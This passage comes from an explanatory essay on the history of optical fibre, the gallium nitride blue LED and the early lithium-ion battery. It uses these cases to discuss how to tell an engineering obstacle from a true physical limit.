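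The most likely explanation is that 1,000 dB/km describes glass a laboratory could easily buy, and 200 dB/km the clearest glass anyone had reported. The lecture doesn't give a sample or a wavelength for the lower figure. It also adds that such glass would limit transmission to a few metres, which fits 1,000 better, since at 200 dB/km nearly two-thirds of the light would survive ten metres. Using 200 instead of 1,000 reduces the improvement needed from 50-fold to 10-fold but makes little difference to the argument, which depended on the physical limit being below the target.

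### Measuring 20 centimetres of silica

In 1966 nobody had shown that glass could be clear enough to lose only 20 dB/km. Kao decided that the best way to persuade doubters was to measure the purest glass he could get, fused silica (pure silicon dioxide). His samples were only about 20 centimetres long. At 20 dB/km, a sample of that length absorbs about 0.1% of the light, and a speck of dirt or a badly polished end could easily hide so small a loss.

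The spectrophotometer, the usual instrument for measuring absorption, wasn't sensitive enough. Kao gives its limit as about 43 dB/km, while Hecht gives about 4,000 dB/km, based on a resolution of 0.01 per centimetre. A resolution of 0.01% per centimetre equals about 43 dB/km, so a lost percent sign may explain the difference. Kao's team built a single-beam instrument that could detect 21.7 dB/km. Kao and Merwin Jones then built a two-beam instrument for comparing samples, which could detect 4.3 dB/km. They measured surface reflection separately with another homemade device.

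At first the silica seemed to lose no light. Kao and Jones knew that nobody would believe this, so they checked everything again and measured a loss of about 5 dB/km in their best samples, at a wavelength of 0.85 microns. This was barely above the limit of their instrument, so the exact value was uncertain, but the loss could have been nearly four times higher and still met the target.

Their paper of April 1969 reported a sample that showed the required performance was possible. Dave Pearson, who ran a small fibre project at Bell Laboratories, told Hecht that it "gave everybody a jolt". Bell added several people to the project. The sample was Infrasil, a commercial silica about 200 times clearer than the glass that STL had described as the best readily available. Infrasil was already on sale, but nobody had measured it well enough to know that it was part of the missing component.

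### Corning's fibre

Clear glass still had to be made into a fibre. In June 1966 William Shaver, a Corning scientist visiting Britain, had brought back a request for a single-mode fibre with a loss below 20 dB/km. Corning gave the problem to Maurer, whose scattering measurements Kao was citing. Hecht quotes Maurer as recalling "no great urgency".

Most groups, including those at Bell Laboratories and the British Post Office, tried to purify ordinary optical glasses, which melt at convenient temperatures. Maurer chose fused silica, mainly because nobody else was using it. Corning had a way of making it very pure. Silicon tetrachloride boils at 58 °C and leaves its impurities behind, and a flame turns the vapour into a fine white soot of silica. Silica had two disadvantages. It softens only at about 1,650 °C, and just one furnace at Corning's research centre could get that hot. It also has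 a lower refractive index than almost any other glass, so Maurer had to deliberately contaminate the core to raise its index. He added titanium dioxide, which Corning already blended with silica for other products.

Maurer's first fibre, a titania-doped rod inside a tube of pure silica, was terrible by his own account. Peter Schultz started spending a tenth of his time on the project in 1967, and Keck joined in January 1968. They traced about half of the loss to titanium, which lost oxygen in the furnace and then absorbed light. The other half came from defects where the core met the cladding, probably caused by dirt in the laboratory. Keck writes that no publication of the day had mentioned this source of loss. Measurements on blocks of glass could not have revealed it, because a block has no boundary between core and cladding.

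To get rid of the defects, Keck and Schultz stopped inserting a rod and deposited the core as soot on the inside of the tube. The soot piled up at the near end until they used an old vacuum cleaner to suck it through. On 7 August 1970 Keck measured 17 dB/km in a 29-metre piece of the new fibre, and two weeks later he measured 16.9 dB/km in a 210-metre piece.

This fibre was too fragile to use because the team had to bake it in oxygen. Baking restored the oxygen that the titania had lost in the furnace, but also grew crystals on the surface that made the glass brittle. The team therefore replaced titania with germania (germanium dioxide), which keeps its oxygen in the furnace. Germania evaporated in Corning's existing process, so they developed a cooler one that built up glass soot in layers on the outside of a rod. In June 1972 they drew a kilometre of fibre and could still see the glow of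 the furnace through it. The new fibre lost 4 dB/km and needed no baking.

The 1966 forecast was right about the figure and the limit, but Corning reached the figure by a different method, making silica from vapour. This silica contained very little iron to begin with, so Corning never had to remove the iron from ordinary glass.

### The laser

A telephone link also needed a light source small enough to feed a fibre and able to run continuously at room temperature for years. Kao was already urging STL's laser group to develop one in the early 1960s. The first semiconductor lasers, made in 1962, worked only in pulses and at very low temperatures. Engineers overcame both limits by sandwiching the light-emitting layer between layers of a different semiconductor, which confined the current and the light. Zhores Alferov's group in Leningrad produced a continuous beam at room temperature in the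 spring of 1970, a few weeks before Izuo Hayashi and Morton Panish at Bell Laboratories, according to Laser Focus World.

These lasers lasted a couple of hours at most. Richard Dixon recalls in *Remembering the Million Hour Laser* that people sometimes called them flashbulbs, and that a Bell vice president thought a reliable version was unattainable. In early 1973 Dixon's colleagues built lasers with a small window in the underside and watched through a microscope as dark lines spread across the working region. These lines were the main reason lasers failed within the first hundred hours or so, and the remedy was to grow the crystals much more cleanly and with less strain. By late 1974 some selected lasers had run for more than a year. In 1977 the group predicted an average life of 1.3 million hours, or nearly 150 years. They extrapolated this figure from accelerated ageing tests, so it was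 much less direct evidence than Keck's measurements of fibre.

The laser may not have been necessary at first. In the early 1970s Bell planned to use LEDs for its 10-kilometre links, with a wider, 50-micron fibre core that was easier to get light into. But lasers were much better sources, and the Chicago service of May 1977 used them. Each fibre in the first-generation systems carried 45 megabits a second, enough for 672 calls. Early systems used the wide core because it was easier to connect, but within a few years Kao's single-mode design replaced it on long routes.

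### Who doubted it, and why

In the early 1960s Ivan Kaminow, a young scientist at Bell Laboratories, suggested sending laser light through optical fibres. His boss, Rudolf Kompfner, asked how transparent the best glass was. Kaminow found in a handbook that silica lost about one decibel per metre, and Kompfner told him to forget the idea. That was reasonable given the figure, but the figure was only for existing glass. Kao asked what caused the loss and whether anyone could remove it, and the answer suggested that the idea was worth pursuing.

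Other doubters had less excuse. Antoni Karbowiak, who led the optical work at STL before Kao, warned him on leaving that he was on a wild goose chase. When Kao visited Bell Laboratories after the paper came out, officials said solids were not transparent enough, and Bell kept most of its optical research on gas lenses. In 1970 a journal at first rejected Corning's report because a reviewer found it hard to imagine a glass with scattering losses below 20 dB/km, although Maurer had published evidence of much lower scattering 14 years earlier.

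Millimetre waveguides also had the advantage of already working. In the slides for his Nobel lecture, *Transmission of Light in Fiber for Optical Communication* (2009), Kao described them as mature and ready for deployment, but wrote of optics that "nothing is sure". A telephone company that needed capacity soon had good reason to prefer waveguides. Bell ended its work on hollow light pipes in 1972 and its millimetre-wave programme in 1975.

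Forecasting when clear glass would arrive became easier in stages. By 1956 Maurer had estimated the physical limit. In 1966 Kao and Hockham added a target well above it and a removable cause for the gap. The 1969 measurement showed that a real material was good enough. Someone who read only the 1966 paper had to trust expert opinion about purification. By mid-1969 the remaining doubt was mostly about turning silica into fibre, which Corning did 16 months after the measurement was published. None of this gave a date in advance. The laser was harder to judge, because until 1973 nobody knew what was making it fail.

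### Below silica's floor

In 1973 Keck, Maurer and Schultz predicted that fibre could reach 0.2 dB/km at a wavelength near 1.55 microns. Researchers at the Japanese telephone company NTT achieved this before the end of the decade by removing traces of water from the glass and using longer wavelengths, which scatter less. Scaling Maurer's 1956 estimate to 1.55 microns gives 0.17 dB/km, the same loss that Hecht reports for mass-produced fibre today.

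The record loss for solid silica fibre fell only from 0.154 dB/km in the mid-1980s to 0.1396 in 2024. Optical amplifiers, which also depended on the work on lasers, made the remaining loss matter less. Dixon describes undersea cables approaching 10,000 kilometres in which simple lasers power the amplifiers and only the lasers on land transmit information.

Researchers tried to get losses below silica's minimum with fluoride glasses, which stay transparent further into the infrared, where scattering is weaker. They expected losses of 0.01 dB/km or even 0.001, based on the kind of calculation that had worked for silica. Kanamori reports that the best result was 0.45 dB/km, far above the predicted losses, in a fibre 60 metres long. Fluoride glass tends to form tiny crystals as it cools, and these scatter light.

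Hollow-core fibre succeeded by keeping most of the light out of the glass. In the design that Petrovich and colleagues tested, light travels through a central hole about 29 microns wide. Glass tubes with smaller tubes nested inside them surround the hole, and their walls, about half a micron thick, reflect the light back into it. The remaining loss comes from light leaking out, roughness on the glass surfaces and tiny bends.

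Early hollow-core fibres lost much more light than silica ones. *Beyond Silica Assumptions* (Saber and Jiang, 2026) traces the record low from about 1.2 dB/km in an older design to 0.65 in 2019 and 0.174 in 2022. Like Kao, Petrovich and colleagues then had a sample too short to measure so small a loss reliably. Different methods gave values from 0.055 to 0.11 dB/km for the same 4-kilometre fibre. They made another fibre, 15 kilometres long, and measured 0.091 dB/km, clearly below the silica record.

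The Chinese manufacturer YOFC has since achieved lower loss. Saber and Jiang (2026), in *Hollow-Core Fiber in Direct-Detection Optical Networks*, list its figure of 0.040 dB/km from early 2026, and in September the company announced 0.032 dB/km, as reported in 快科技's *创全球最低传输损耗纪录！长飞空芯光纤衰减突破至0.032dB/km* (2026). Petrovich and colleagues calculate that wider cores could reach about 0.018 dB/km, but the fibre would be stiffer and tolerate only gentle bends.

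In November 2026 China Telecom, YOFC and the equipment maker ZTE sent 64 terabits a second in each direction over 1,007 kilometres of hollow-core fibre, according to Xinhua's *China completes 1,000-km hollow-core fiber transmission verification* (2026). Carbon dioxide and other gases in the core absorb certain wavelengths, so the team replaced the air with argon and kept the loss of the whole link below 0.1 dB/km, as 崔 (2026) reports in *一周科技热词丨创下新纪录！他们给光修了一条“气体高速公路”*. The fibre is already in commercial use. Microsoft has live traffic on more than 1,200 kilometres of it, and a line connects Shenzhen and Hong Kong. Saber and Jiang judge that loss is no longer a barrier to deployment. Hollow-core fibre still costs more than ordinary fibre, and nobody yet sells standard connectors for it.

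## Ask whether the component is hard or impossible: the blue LED

Kao had a calculation showing that the physical limit on loss in glass was well below what a telephone line could tolerate, but researchers trying to make a blue LED had no similar evidence that their goal was possible. By the mid-1970s most of them had given up on gallium nitride, the material that eventually worked, and a respected theory implied that nobody could ever make the kind of gallium nitride an efficient LED needs. Isamu Akasaki and Hiroshi Amano at Nagoya University made it in 1989, and Shuji Nakamura at Nichia turned it into a bright commercial LED in 1993. The three shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Physics.

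### How an LED makes light

The electrons in a semiconductor fill a lower band of energies and leave a higher band almost empty. The band gap is the range of energies between the two, which no electron in a perfect crystal can have. An electron that drops across the gap loses about that much energy and can release it as a photon, a particle of light. A wider gap gives a more energetic photon and a shorter wavelength. The wavelength in nanometres is about 1,240 divided by the gap in electronvolts (eV). Blue light, at 445 to 480 nanometres, therefore needs a gap of at least 2.6 to 2.8 eV, as Akasaki (2014) explains in *Fascinated Journeys into Blue Light*. Silicon's gap is only 1.1 eV, and gallium arsenide, at 1.4 eV, emits infrared.

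An LED needs a steady supply of electrons in the upper band and of holes, or empty places, in the lower one. Manufacturers provide both by doping the crystal, which means adding a little of another element. Some dopants, called donors, contribute spare electrons and make the crystal n-type. Others, called acceptors, capture electrons from the lower band and make the crystal p-type, leaving holes that move through it like positive charges. The two types meet at a p–n junction within one continuous crystal. A voltage pushes electrons and holes towards each other, and the electrons drop into the holes and emit light.

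Some of the electrons produce heat instead. Nakamura (2014), in *Background Story of the Invention of Efficient Blue InGaN Light Emitting Diodes*, gives the fraction that produce light as

*Bn*² / (*An* + *Bn*² + *Cn*³)

where *n* is the concentration of injected electrons or holes, and *A*, *B* and *C* are constants. The *An* term is the loss at crystal defects, and the *Cn*³ term is a loss that matters only at high concentrations. If *An* is 100 times *Bn*², about 1% of the electrons produce light. Passing the same current through a layer a tenth as thick raises *n* roughly tenfold and the fraction to about 9%. LED makers do this with a double heterostructure, the same kind of sandwich as in the lasers for optical fibre, with outer layers that have a wider gap.

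The efficiency also depends on whether the gap is direct or indirect. In a direct-gap crystal, an electron can drop into a hole and emit a photon. In an indirect-gap crystal, the electron and the hole have different momenta, so the electron must also exchange momentum with a vibration of the crystal. That happens less often, so more of the energy turns into heat.

Red and green LEDs cannot make white light without blue, because red and green light mix to yellow. A blue LED can also make white light on its own with a coating of phosphor, a material that absorbs some of the blue light and re-emits it as yellow. Ordinary phosphors only lower the energy of light, so they cannot turn red or green light into blue, which has more energy. Brightness was also a difficulty, because the eye's response to pure blue is only 3% of its response to yellow-green (Amano, 2014, *Growth of GaN on Sapphire via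 Low-Temperature Deposited Buffer Layer*). A blue LED therefore has to emit about 30 times as much power as a yellow-green one to look equally bright.

### Two obstacles in gallium nitride

Gallium nitride has a direct band gap of 3.4 eV, wide enough to emit ultraviolet light. Adding dopants or indium can shift the emission to blue. Researchers at Philips considered gallium nitride for lighting as early as the late 1950s, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Efficient blue light-emitting diodes leading to bright and energy-saving white light sources* (2014). They could make only a powder of tiny crystals, which they could not use to make a p-n junction, so they turned to gallium phosphide.

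The first obstacle was the lack of a matching crystal on which to grow gallium nitride. Growing a large crystal of gallium nitride from a solution takes pressures and temperatures like those needed for diamond. The alternative is to deposit a thin film from gases onto a crystal of another material, called the substrate, so that the film's atoms line up with those below. This works best when the two materials have almost the same atomic spacing, and Akasaki notes that even a 1% mismatch normally makes it difficult to grow a good film. The substrate also has to survive ammonia, the usual source of nitrogen, at about 1,000 °C. Sapphire does, but its mismatch with gallium nitride is 16%.

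The second obstacle was that nobody could make p-type gallium nitride. The films came out n-type even without deliberate doping, and adding acceptors produced at best a crystal that barely conducted.

### RCA tries and stops

In the spring of 1968 James Tietjen, a chemist at RCA, wanted a blue LED for a flat colour television. He asked Herbert Maruska, a young researcher, to grow gallium nitride by passing gallium chloride and ammonia over a hot substrate. *The Logics of Materials Innovation* (Lécuyer and Ueyama, 2013) describes more than eight months of experiments. Maruska chose sapphire for the substrate because the laboratory had plenty of it, left over from colleagues' work on radiation-resistant circuits. At around 600 °C he got white powder. He raised the temperature to 900 °C and, in November 1968, grew the first single-crystal films.

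Maruska then tried zinc, magnesium, cadmium and mercury as acceptors, but none produced p-type material. In 1971 the physicist Jacques Pankove redirected the group to a metal–insulator–semiconductor (MIS) LED, which does not need a p-type layer. A voltage drives electrons from n-type gallium nitride into a thin insulating layer full of zinc atoms. Collisions knock electrons off the zinc, which emits light when other electrons replace them. RCA's devices glowed green and blue, and Maruska's magnesium version glowed violet, but they were all dim.

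Tietjen ended the project in 1974. Lécuyer and Ueyama attribute this to the failure to make p-type material and RCA's loss of television sales to Japanese companies. The historian Benjamin Gross (2014), in *How America Lighted the Way for a Japanese Nobel*, puts more weight on budget cuts after RCA withdrew from the computer market. Money probably decided the timing, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Bell Laboratories, Philips, Hitachi and Toshiba abandoned gallium nitride at around the same time. By Akasaki's count, published papers on the material rose from 4 in 1969 to 34 in 1975, then declined for a decade.

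### Why p-type material looked impossible

The theoretical case against p-type gallium nitride was self-compensation, an effect that Akasaki and Amano both trace to a 1964 paper by G. Mandel. An acceptor added to a crystal can capture an electron from the lower band and leave a hole. But the crystal might instead form a defect that donates an electron, such as a gap where a nitrogen atom should be. The acceptor then takes that electron, and no hole appears. Forming the defect takes energy, but energy is released when the electron drops from the defect to the acceptor, and a wider band gap releases more. If the gap were wide enough, a donor defect would form for every added acceptor, so doping could not make the crystal p-type.

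This was a serious argument because it also explained why researchers could not make p-type zinc selenide, and it fitted every failed experiment with gallium nitride. But the conclusion depended on how much energy it takes to form the defects, which is hard to establish in a crystal that contains many other defects. The failures also had more ordinary possible explanations. Akasaki reports that films grown directly on sapphire contained more than 10¹⁹ unwanted electrons per cubic centimetre, and acceptors have to absorb all of these before any holes can appear. *A modern perspective on the history of semiconductor nitride blue light sources* attributes the poor efficiency of the 1970s devices to contamination from the growth method.

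Pankove treated the question as open. In a 1973 review he listed two main goals for the field: strain-free crystals and a high concentration of an acceptor that readily releases its holes. These were the right goals, but nobody knew how to reach either.

### A soft layer on the sapphire

Akasaki began growing gallium nitride in 1973 at a research institute belonging to the electronics company Matsushita. By 1978 his group had an MIS LED with an efficiency (photons emitted per electron supplied) of 0.12%, then a record. According to Lécuyer and Ueyama, Matsushita made about 10,000 of these LEDs but never sold them, because cracks and pits in the crystals ruined too many.

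That same year Akasaki looked at some of the cracked crystals under a microscope and saw tiny regions of high quality. This showed that gallium nitride could form good crystals on sapphire, at least over tiny areas, though not that p-type gallium nitride was possible. He decided to go back to crystal growth and moved to Nagoya University in 1981. No government agency would pay for work on gallium nitride, so he diverted money from grants for other semiconductors.

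His group switched to a method that carries the gallium in an organic compound. This allows finer control than using gallium chloride, and the reaction does not run backwards. Amano and another student, Yasuo Koide, built the reactor themselves. They raised the speed of the gases from 2 to about 430 centimetres a second. The gases then had less time to react before reaching the sapphire, and the heat disturbed their flow less. The films became more even, but still had pits and cracks.

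In February 1985 Amano decided to put a thin layer of aluminium nitride on the sapphire before growing the gallium nitride, because he had noticed that Koide's aluminium-containing crystals were smoother. Good aluminium nitride needs more than 1,200 °C, which the ageing heater could not reach. Amano remembered a colleague's account of growing boron phosphide on silicon, a pair that also has a 16% mismatch, by first supplying a little phosphorus as a starting point for the crystal. He therefore deposited the aluminium nitride at a low temperature and grew gallium nitride on top. The sample was so clear that he thought he had forgotten to turn on the gallium.

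The layer works because its crystal structure is poor. At about 500 °C, aluminium nitride forms a film 30 to 50 nanometres thick with almost no crystal order. As the reactor heats up to 1,000 °C, the film turns into a dense mass of columns about 10 nanometres wide, and a small column of gallium nitride starts growing on top of each. The columns can tilt and twist slightly, which takes up the strain from the mismatch. Those pointing straight up grow fastest and crowd out the rest. They then widen into islands that all face the same way and merge into a smooth film. Defects become much rarer after about 300 nanometres of growth. Akasaki's group published the result in 1986. The number of unwanted electrons fell to about 10¹⁷ per cubic centimetre, and later below 10¹⁵.

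Akasaki says the soft layer was his idea, while Amano remembers it as a lucky accident. Lécuyer and Ueyama report both accounts, and add that growers of other semiconductors had used low-temperature layers since the early 1960s. Another Japanese group had grown gallium nitride on aluminium nitride in 1983 by a different method. So the solution to the mismatch was available for years before anyone combined it with the right growth method.

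### The electron beam

With clean crystals, Amano could try again to make p-type material. He started with zinc, which failed. In 1988, while measuring the light a zinc-doped sample gave off under an electron beam, he noticed that the blue glow grew stronger and stayed stronger. Russian scientists had published the same effect in 1984. The sample still was not p-type, but the change suggested that the beam was affecting the acceptors.

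Amano then found a textbook graph indicating that magnesium should be a better acceptor than zinc. The magnesium compound he needed was expensive, and he had to beg Akasaki to buy it. In 1989 he and another student, Masahiro Kito, grew magnesium-doped films. The films barely conducted until the students put them under the electron beam. A quick test with a heated probe then indicated p-type conduction. Amano knew that nobody would trust that test, so Kito measured the Hall effect. In this test a magnetic field pushes the moving charges to one side of the sample, and the sign of the resulting voltage shows whether they behave as positive or negative. Kito found that they behaved as positive charges, which confirmed p-type conduction.

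This experiment refuted the claim that p-type gallium nitride was impossible. The material had only 2 × 10¹⁶ holes per cubic centimetre, but one reliable counterexample was enough. The group also built a p–n junction LED from the material, though they could not yet explain why the beam worked.

### A new reactor, and the hydrogen

Nakamura had never published a paper when he began working on gallium nitride at Nichia in 1989. He wanted a doctorate, which in Japan he could earn by publishing five papers, and he chose the material partly because few people were writing about it. He did not expect to invent a blue LED. Nichia had paid $2 million for a reactor designed for gallium arsenide, and for months the reactor produced either nothing or a black film.

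The Nagoya reactor made good crystals, but only over small areas, and its very fast gas flow was hard to reproduce. Nakamura spent a year and a half rebuilding his own, changing it in the mornings and growing samples in the afternoons. In his final design, one gas flow carried the ingredients across the sapphire, and another pressed them gently down onto it from above. It grew even films on discs two inches across. He also replaced the aluminium nitride layer with a low-temperature layer of gallium nitride, because aluminium contaminated the reactor. Electron mobility, or how easily electrons move through a crystal, is a standard measure of crystal quality. In 1991 it reached 600 square centimetres per volt-second in Nakamura's films, compared with 450 in Nagoya's best.

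The electron beam was too slow for a factory because it had to sweep over each sample. In 1992 Nakamura's team found that heating magnesium-doped films above about 400 °C in nitrogen also made them p-type. According to Lécuyer and Ueyama, they discovered this by chance. The heat treatment, called annealing, works on many discs at once. It gave 3 × 10¹⁷ holes per cubic centimetre, 15 times as many as the Nagoya group had obtained in 1989.

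The team then tried to reverse the process by reheating films that were already p-type, some in nitrogen and some in ammonia. The films in nitrogen kept a low resistivity of 2 to 8 ohm-centimetres, while the resistivity of those in ammonia rose to about a million ohm-centimetres above 600 °C. Hot ammonia releases hydrogen atoms, which enter the crystal and bind to the magnesium, preventing it from acting as an acceptor. Heating without hydrogen nearby breaks the bond and lets the hydrogen escape. RCA had also used ammonia, which had probably been disabling Maruska's magnesium as he added it.

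Others had come close to this explanation. Amano credits J. A. Van Vechten with first naming hydrogen as the cause. The physicist Gertrude Neumark Rothschild had applied for a patent in 1988 on improving wide-gap semiconductors by driving out hydrogen. Pankove had shown in 1983 that hydrogen disables dopants in silicon, nine years after RCA closed his gallium nitride project. In their 2014 Nobel lectures, Nakamura attributed the electron beam's effect to heating, while Akasaki said the beam broke the bonds by exciting electrons. Akasaki pointed out that the beam also worked on chilled samples, which is hard to explain by heating.

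The order of the discoveries mattered. Akasaki argues that removing the hydrogen would have achieved little while the crystals were full of unwanted electrons. RCA's films would probably have stayed n-type even if Maruska had annealed them correctly.

Good p-type gallium nitride is still difficult to use. Magnesium binds its holes with an energy of about 0.2 eV, several times the typical thermal energy at room temperature, so only a small share of them are free to move. In 2026, Semiconductor Today still described electrical contacts to the material as tricky to make.

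### From a dim junction to a product

Nakamura thought a useful LED had to emit well over a milliwatt, and plain gallium nitride junctions emitted far less. He needed a double heterostructure, with a middle layer of indium gallium nitride to trap the electrons and holes. Indium also narrows the band gap, which sets the colour. But indium boils off the surface at the 1,000 °C that gallium nitride needs, and at much lower temperatures the crystal is poor. Takashi Matsuoka's group at NTT grew the alloy in 1989 with a very large supply of ammonia. In 1992 Nakamura and his colleague Takashi Mukai grew layers at around 800 °C that shone violet and blue at room temperature.

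The table combines figures from Nakamura's and Akasaki's lectures.

| Year | Device | Efficiency | Light output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Matsushita, MIS | 0.12% | – |
| 1991 | Nichia, plain junction | 0.18% | 0.042 mW |
| 1992 | Nagoya, double heterostructure without indium (blue and ultraviolet) | 1.5% | – |
| 1993 | Nichia, first with an indium layer | 0.22% | 0.125 mW |
| October 1993 | Toyoda Gosei, MIS | – | 0.07 mW |
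| November 1993 | Nichia's product | 2.7% | 1.5 mW |
| Mid-1990s | Nichia, much thinner indium layer | 9.1% | 5 mW |

The 1991 efficiency of 0.18% looks too high. An output of 0.042 milliwatts at the stated current of 20 milliamps gives an efficiency of about 0.07%, so the 0.18% may come from a different current. Light output is the safer comparison, and it rose 36-fold between the 1991 junction and the product.

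Nichia's product had a brightness of more than one candela, roughly that of a candle. How much brighter it was than earlier blue LEDs depends on the comparison. The proposed plaque text in IEEE's *Realization of Blue Light Emitting Diode, 1989-1993* calls Nakamura's device 1,000 times brighter than earlier work, but Toyoda Gosei, a car-parts maker working with Akasaki, had announced an LED with a fifth of a candela only a month before. Nichia first charged $18.75 for each LED, when red ones cost pennies. By the spring of 1995 it was making two million blue LEDs a month.

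### The rival bets

Silicon carbide was the cautious choice. Its 3.0 eV gap is wide enough, and in the 1970s it was the only wide-gap semiconductor in which anyone could make a p–n junction. The American company Cree began selling a silicon carbide blue LED in 1989, according to rAVe Pubs' *The Blue LED Problem*, but it was very inefficient. Akasaki had never been interested in the material because its gap is indirect. This results from the arrangement of atoms in the crystal, so purer silicon carbide would have had the same problem.

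Most researchers preferred zinc selenide. Its gap of 2.7 eV is almost exactly right for blue. The gap is also direct, which was one of the material's attractions. Akasaki lists it correctly, but the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences calls it indirect. Zinc selenide also grows well on gallium arsenide, with a mismatch of about 0.3%. Its films had fewer than 1,000 dislocations (lines along which the atoms are out of place) per square centimetre, while gallium nitride had about a billion. At a Japanese physics conference in 1992, about 500 people attended the zinc selenide sessions, and about five, including Akasaki, Amano and Nakamura, attended those on gallium nitride.

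For a time the majority seemed to be right. Around 1990 researchers made p-type zinc selenide by doping it with nitrogen, and in 1991 they built a blue-green laser from it. But the devices soon failed. The atoms in zinc selenide are weakly bound, so the crystal is easily damaged, and it has to be grown at low temperatures, which lowers its quality. Akasaki had worried about both problems from the start. Researchers eventually gave up on making the devices last.

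Researchers preferred zinc selenide partly because of a rule that efficient, long-lived LEDs need fewer than 1,000 dislocations per square centimetre. The rule came from experience with arsenides and phosphides, and Nakamura says that plain gallium nitride behaves much like them. But indium gallium nitride shines brightly even with a billion dislocations per square centimetre. One explanation is that the indium is spread unevenly, so electrons and holes get caught in indium-rich spots and emit light before they can reach a dislocation. In 2014 Nakamura still considered this unproven. Nobody could have counted on indium gallium nitride tolerating so many dislocations, so the success of gallium nitride owed something to luck as well as persistence.

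### Telling an unexplained failure from a proved limit

By 1974 several laboratories had failed to make p-type gallium nitride, but their failures were weaker evidence than they appeared. Suppose somebody had started by giving it a 50% chance of being possible, and each attempt a 20% chance of success if it was. Ten independent failures would cut the 50% to about 10%. But if all ten attempts shared a flaw, so that they would succeed or fail together, they would count as one attempt and the probability would fall only to 44%. The real attempts shared at least two flaws, since researchers used ammonia and grew gallium nitride directly on sapphire. Before counting failures, it helps to list what they had in common, especially the steps that everybody regarded as routine.

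A proved limit starts from a property that every sample of a material must have, such as scattering in glass or the indirect gap of silicon carbide. Even then, one has to check exactly what the limit rules out. An indirect gap makes a material a poor source of light, but it does not make an LED impossible. Gallium phosphide also has an indirect gap, and manufacturers were selling red and green LEDs made from it by the late 1960s.

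The self-compensation argument was in between. It described a real mechanism, but showing that this mechanism always prevents p-type conduction required knowing energies that nobody had established for gallium nitride. The argument applied equally to zinc selenide, where it also turned out not to be decisive. A sceptic in 1974 could fairly have called p-type gallium nitride unlikely, but not impossible.

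Differences between samples are another clue. A limit set by the material applies to every piece of it, so if a few tiny regions are much better than the rest, the growth process is probably at fault. Akasaki saw this evidence about crystal quality under a microscope in 1978 and acted on it. Until 1989 he had no such evidence about p-type conduction, and his confidence was mostly intuition.

An unexplained failure is not a reason to expect success either. Weak bonding plausibly explains why zinc selenide devices had short lives, but it does not prove that every such device must fail early. Once gallium nitride worked, few people had reason to investigate whether zinc selenide devices could last longer.

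## Look for a second missing component: the lithium-ion battery

Gallium nitride had a second fault, because even the cleaner crystals contained hydrogen that disabled their acceptors. The rechargeable lithium battery had a longer series of faults. The American oil company Exxon began work on it in 1972, and Sony sold the first lithium-ion battery in 1991. In between, researchers replaced both electrodes and the liquid between them, and nearly every change exposed a problem that nobody had needed to solve before. Stanley Whittingham, John Goodenough and Akira Yoshino shared the 2019 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the main steps.

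### How a rechargeable cell works

A battery cell has two electrodes, with an electrolyte between them that lets ions (charged atoms) through but not electrons. As a lithium cell discharges, lithium atoms in the anode, the negative electrode, give up electrons. The electrons travel through the device being powered to the cathode, the positive electrode, while the lithium ions cross the electrolyte to the cathode. Charging moves both back to the anode. A porous sheet called the separator keeps the electrodes from touching and short-circuiting the cell.

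The energy in a cell is its voltage times the charge it can deliver, so one ampere-hour at 2 volts is 2 watt-hours (Wh). Water-based electrolytes limit most cells to about 1.5 volts, because a higher voltage splits the water into hydrogen and oxygen. Nickel–cadmium cells give 1.2 volts and typically store 40 to 60 Wh per kilogram. Lead–acid cells reach 2 volts because water breaks down slowly on lead, but lead is so heavy that they store only 30 to 40 Wh per kilogram.

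Lithium is the lightest metal and gives up its electrons very readily, so a lithium battery could combine high voltage with low weight. Lithium reacts with water, but the electrolyte can use organic solvents instead, which tolerate 4 volts or more. Non-rechargeable lithium batteries were already on sale when Yoshino started work in 1981, but the difficulty was making them rechargeable.

### Exxon's cell

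Whittingham joined Exxon in 1972, free to work on any kind of energy except petroleum and chemicals, according to Inside Climate News' *Nobel Prize in Chemistry Honors 3 Who Enabled a ‘Fossil Fuel-Free World’*. His group was making superconductors by intercalation, slipping atoms or molecules between the layers of a solid. In *The Origins of the Lithium Battery*, Whittingham (2019) recalls that tantalum disulphide took up potassium even from a solution in water, which showed that the reaction released a lot of energy. If the reaction could also run backwards, it could store energy in a battery.

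Whittingham chose titanium disulphide for the cathode because it was the lightest material of its kind and conducted electricity well. It can take in one lithium ion per titanium atom, swells by less than 10% and returns to its original structure when the lithium leaves. In 1976 he reported a cell with a lithium metal anode that gave 2.5 volts. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2019* (2019) describes a test in which such a cell survived 1,100 charges, though under gentle conditions. Exxon built cells of up to 45 Wh and showed large ones at an electric vehicle show in Chicago in 1977.

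The next problem was the anode. Charging deposits lithium back onto the metal unevenly. A small bump attracts more lithium than the flat surface around it, so it grows into a needle called a dendrite. Some dendrites break off, and the cell loses their lithium. Others grow through the separator and short-circuit the cell, which can then catch fire. Non-rechargeable batteries don't have this problem, and in a rechargeable battery, a poor cathode would have worn out before the dendrites had time to grow.

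Exxon's fixes created new problems. When one salt in the electrolyte proved unstable, Exxon replaced it with another, but lithium deposited less evenly from the new salt. Exxon also replaced the pure lithium with a lithium–aluminium alloy, which was safer but shortened the battery's life (Crabtree, Kócs and Trahey, 2015, *History of the lithium-ion battery*).

Some accounts say Exxon ended its work on lithium batteries in 1977 because of safety, but Whittingham writes that the company kept building them into the early 1980s. Safety was probably not the only reason it stopped. The titanium disulphide in the batteries cost about $1,000 a kilogram and gave off toxic hydrogen sulphide when it met moisture. Enthusiasm for electric cars had also died out by the end of the 1970s, according to Batteries International. Many battery researchers concluded that the missing component was a way to stop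 dendrites, and they spent the following decades looking for one.

### A cathode that already contains lithium

Goodenough, at Oxford, was looking for a higher voltage. He writes in *The Pathway to Discovering Practical Cathode Materials for the Rechargeable Li+-ion Battery* (2019) that he did not expect any layered sulphide to improve on titanium disulphide. A safer anode would lower the voltage further, leaving a battery no better than nickel–metal hydride.

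Oxygen attracts electrons more strongly than sulphur does, so an oxide cathode should give a higher voltage than a sulphide one. But layers of metal oxide repel each other too strongly to stay stacked without lithium ions between them. Goodenough therefore started with oxides that already contained lithium and asked how much of it he could remove. In 1980 his group reported that lithium cobalt oxide gave about 4 volts against lithium metal, and that more than half of its lithium could leave and return.

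The new cathode was worse in other ways. It conducts electricity less well than titanium disulphide, so manufacturers have to mix in carbon powder. Its structure changes when about half of the lithium has left, which limits how much charge it can usefully store. If it overheats, it can release oxygen, which can feed a fire.

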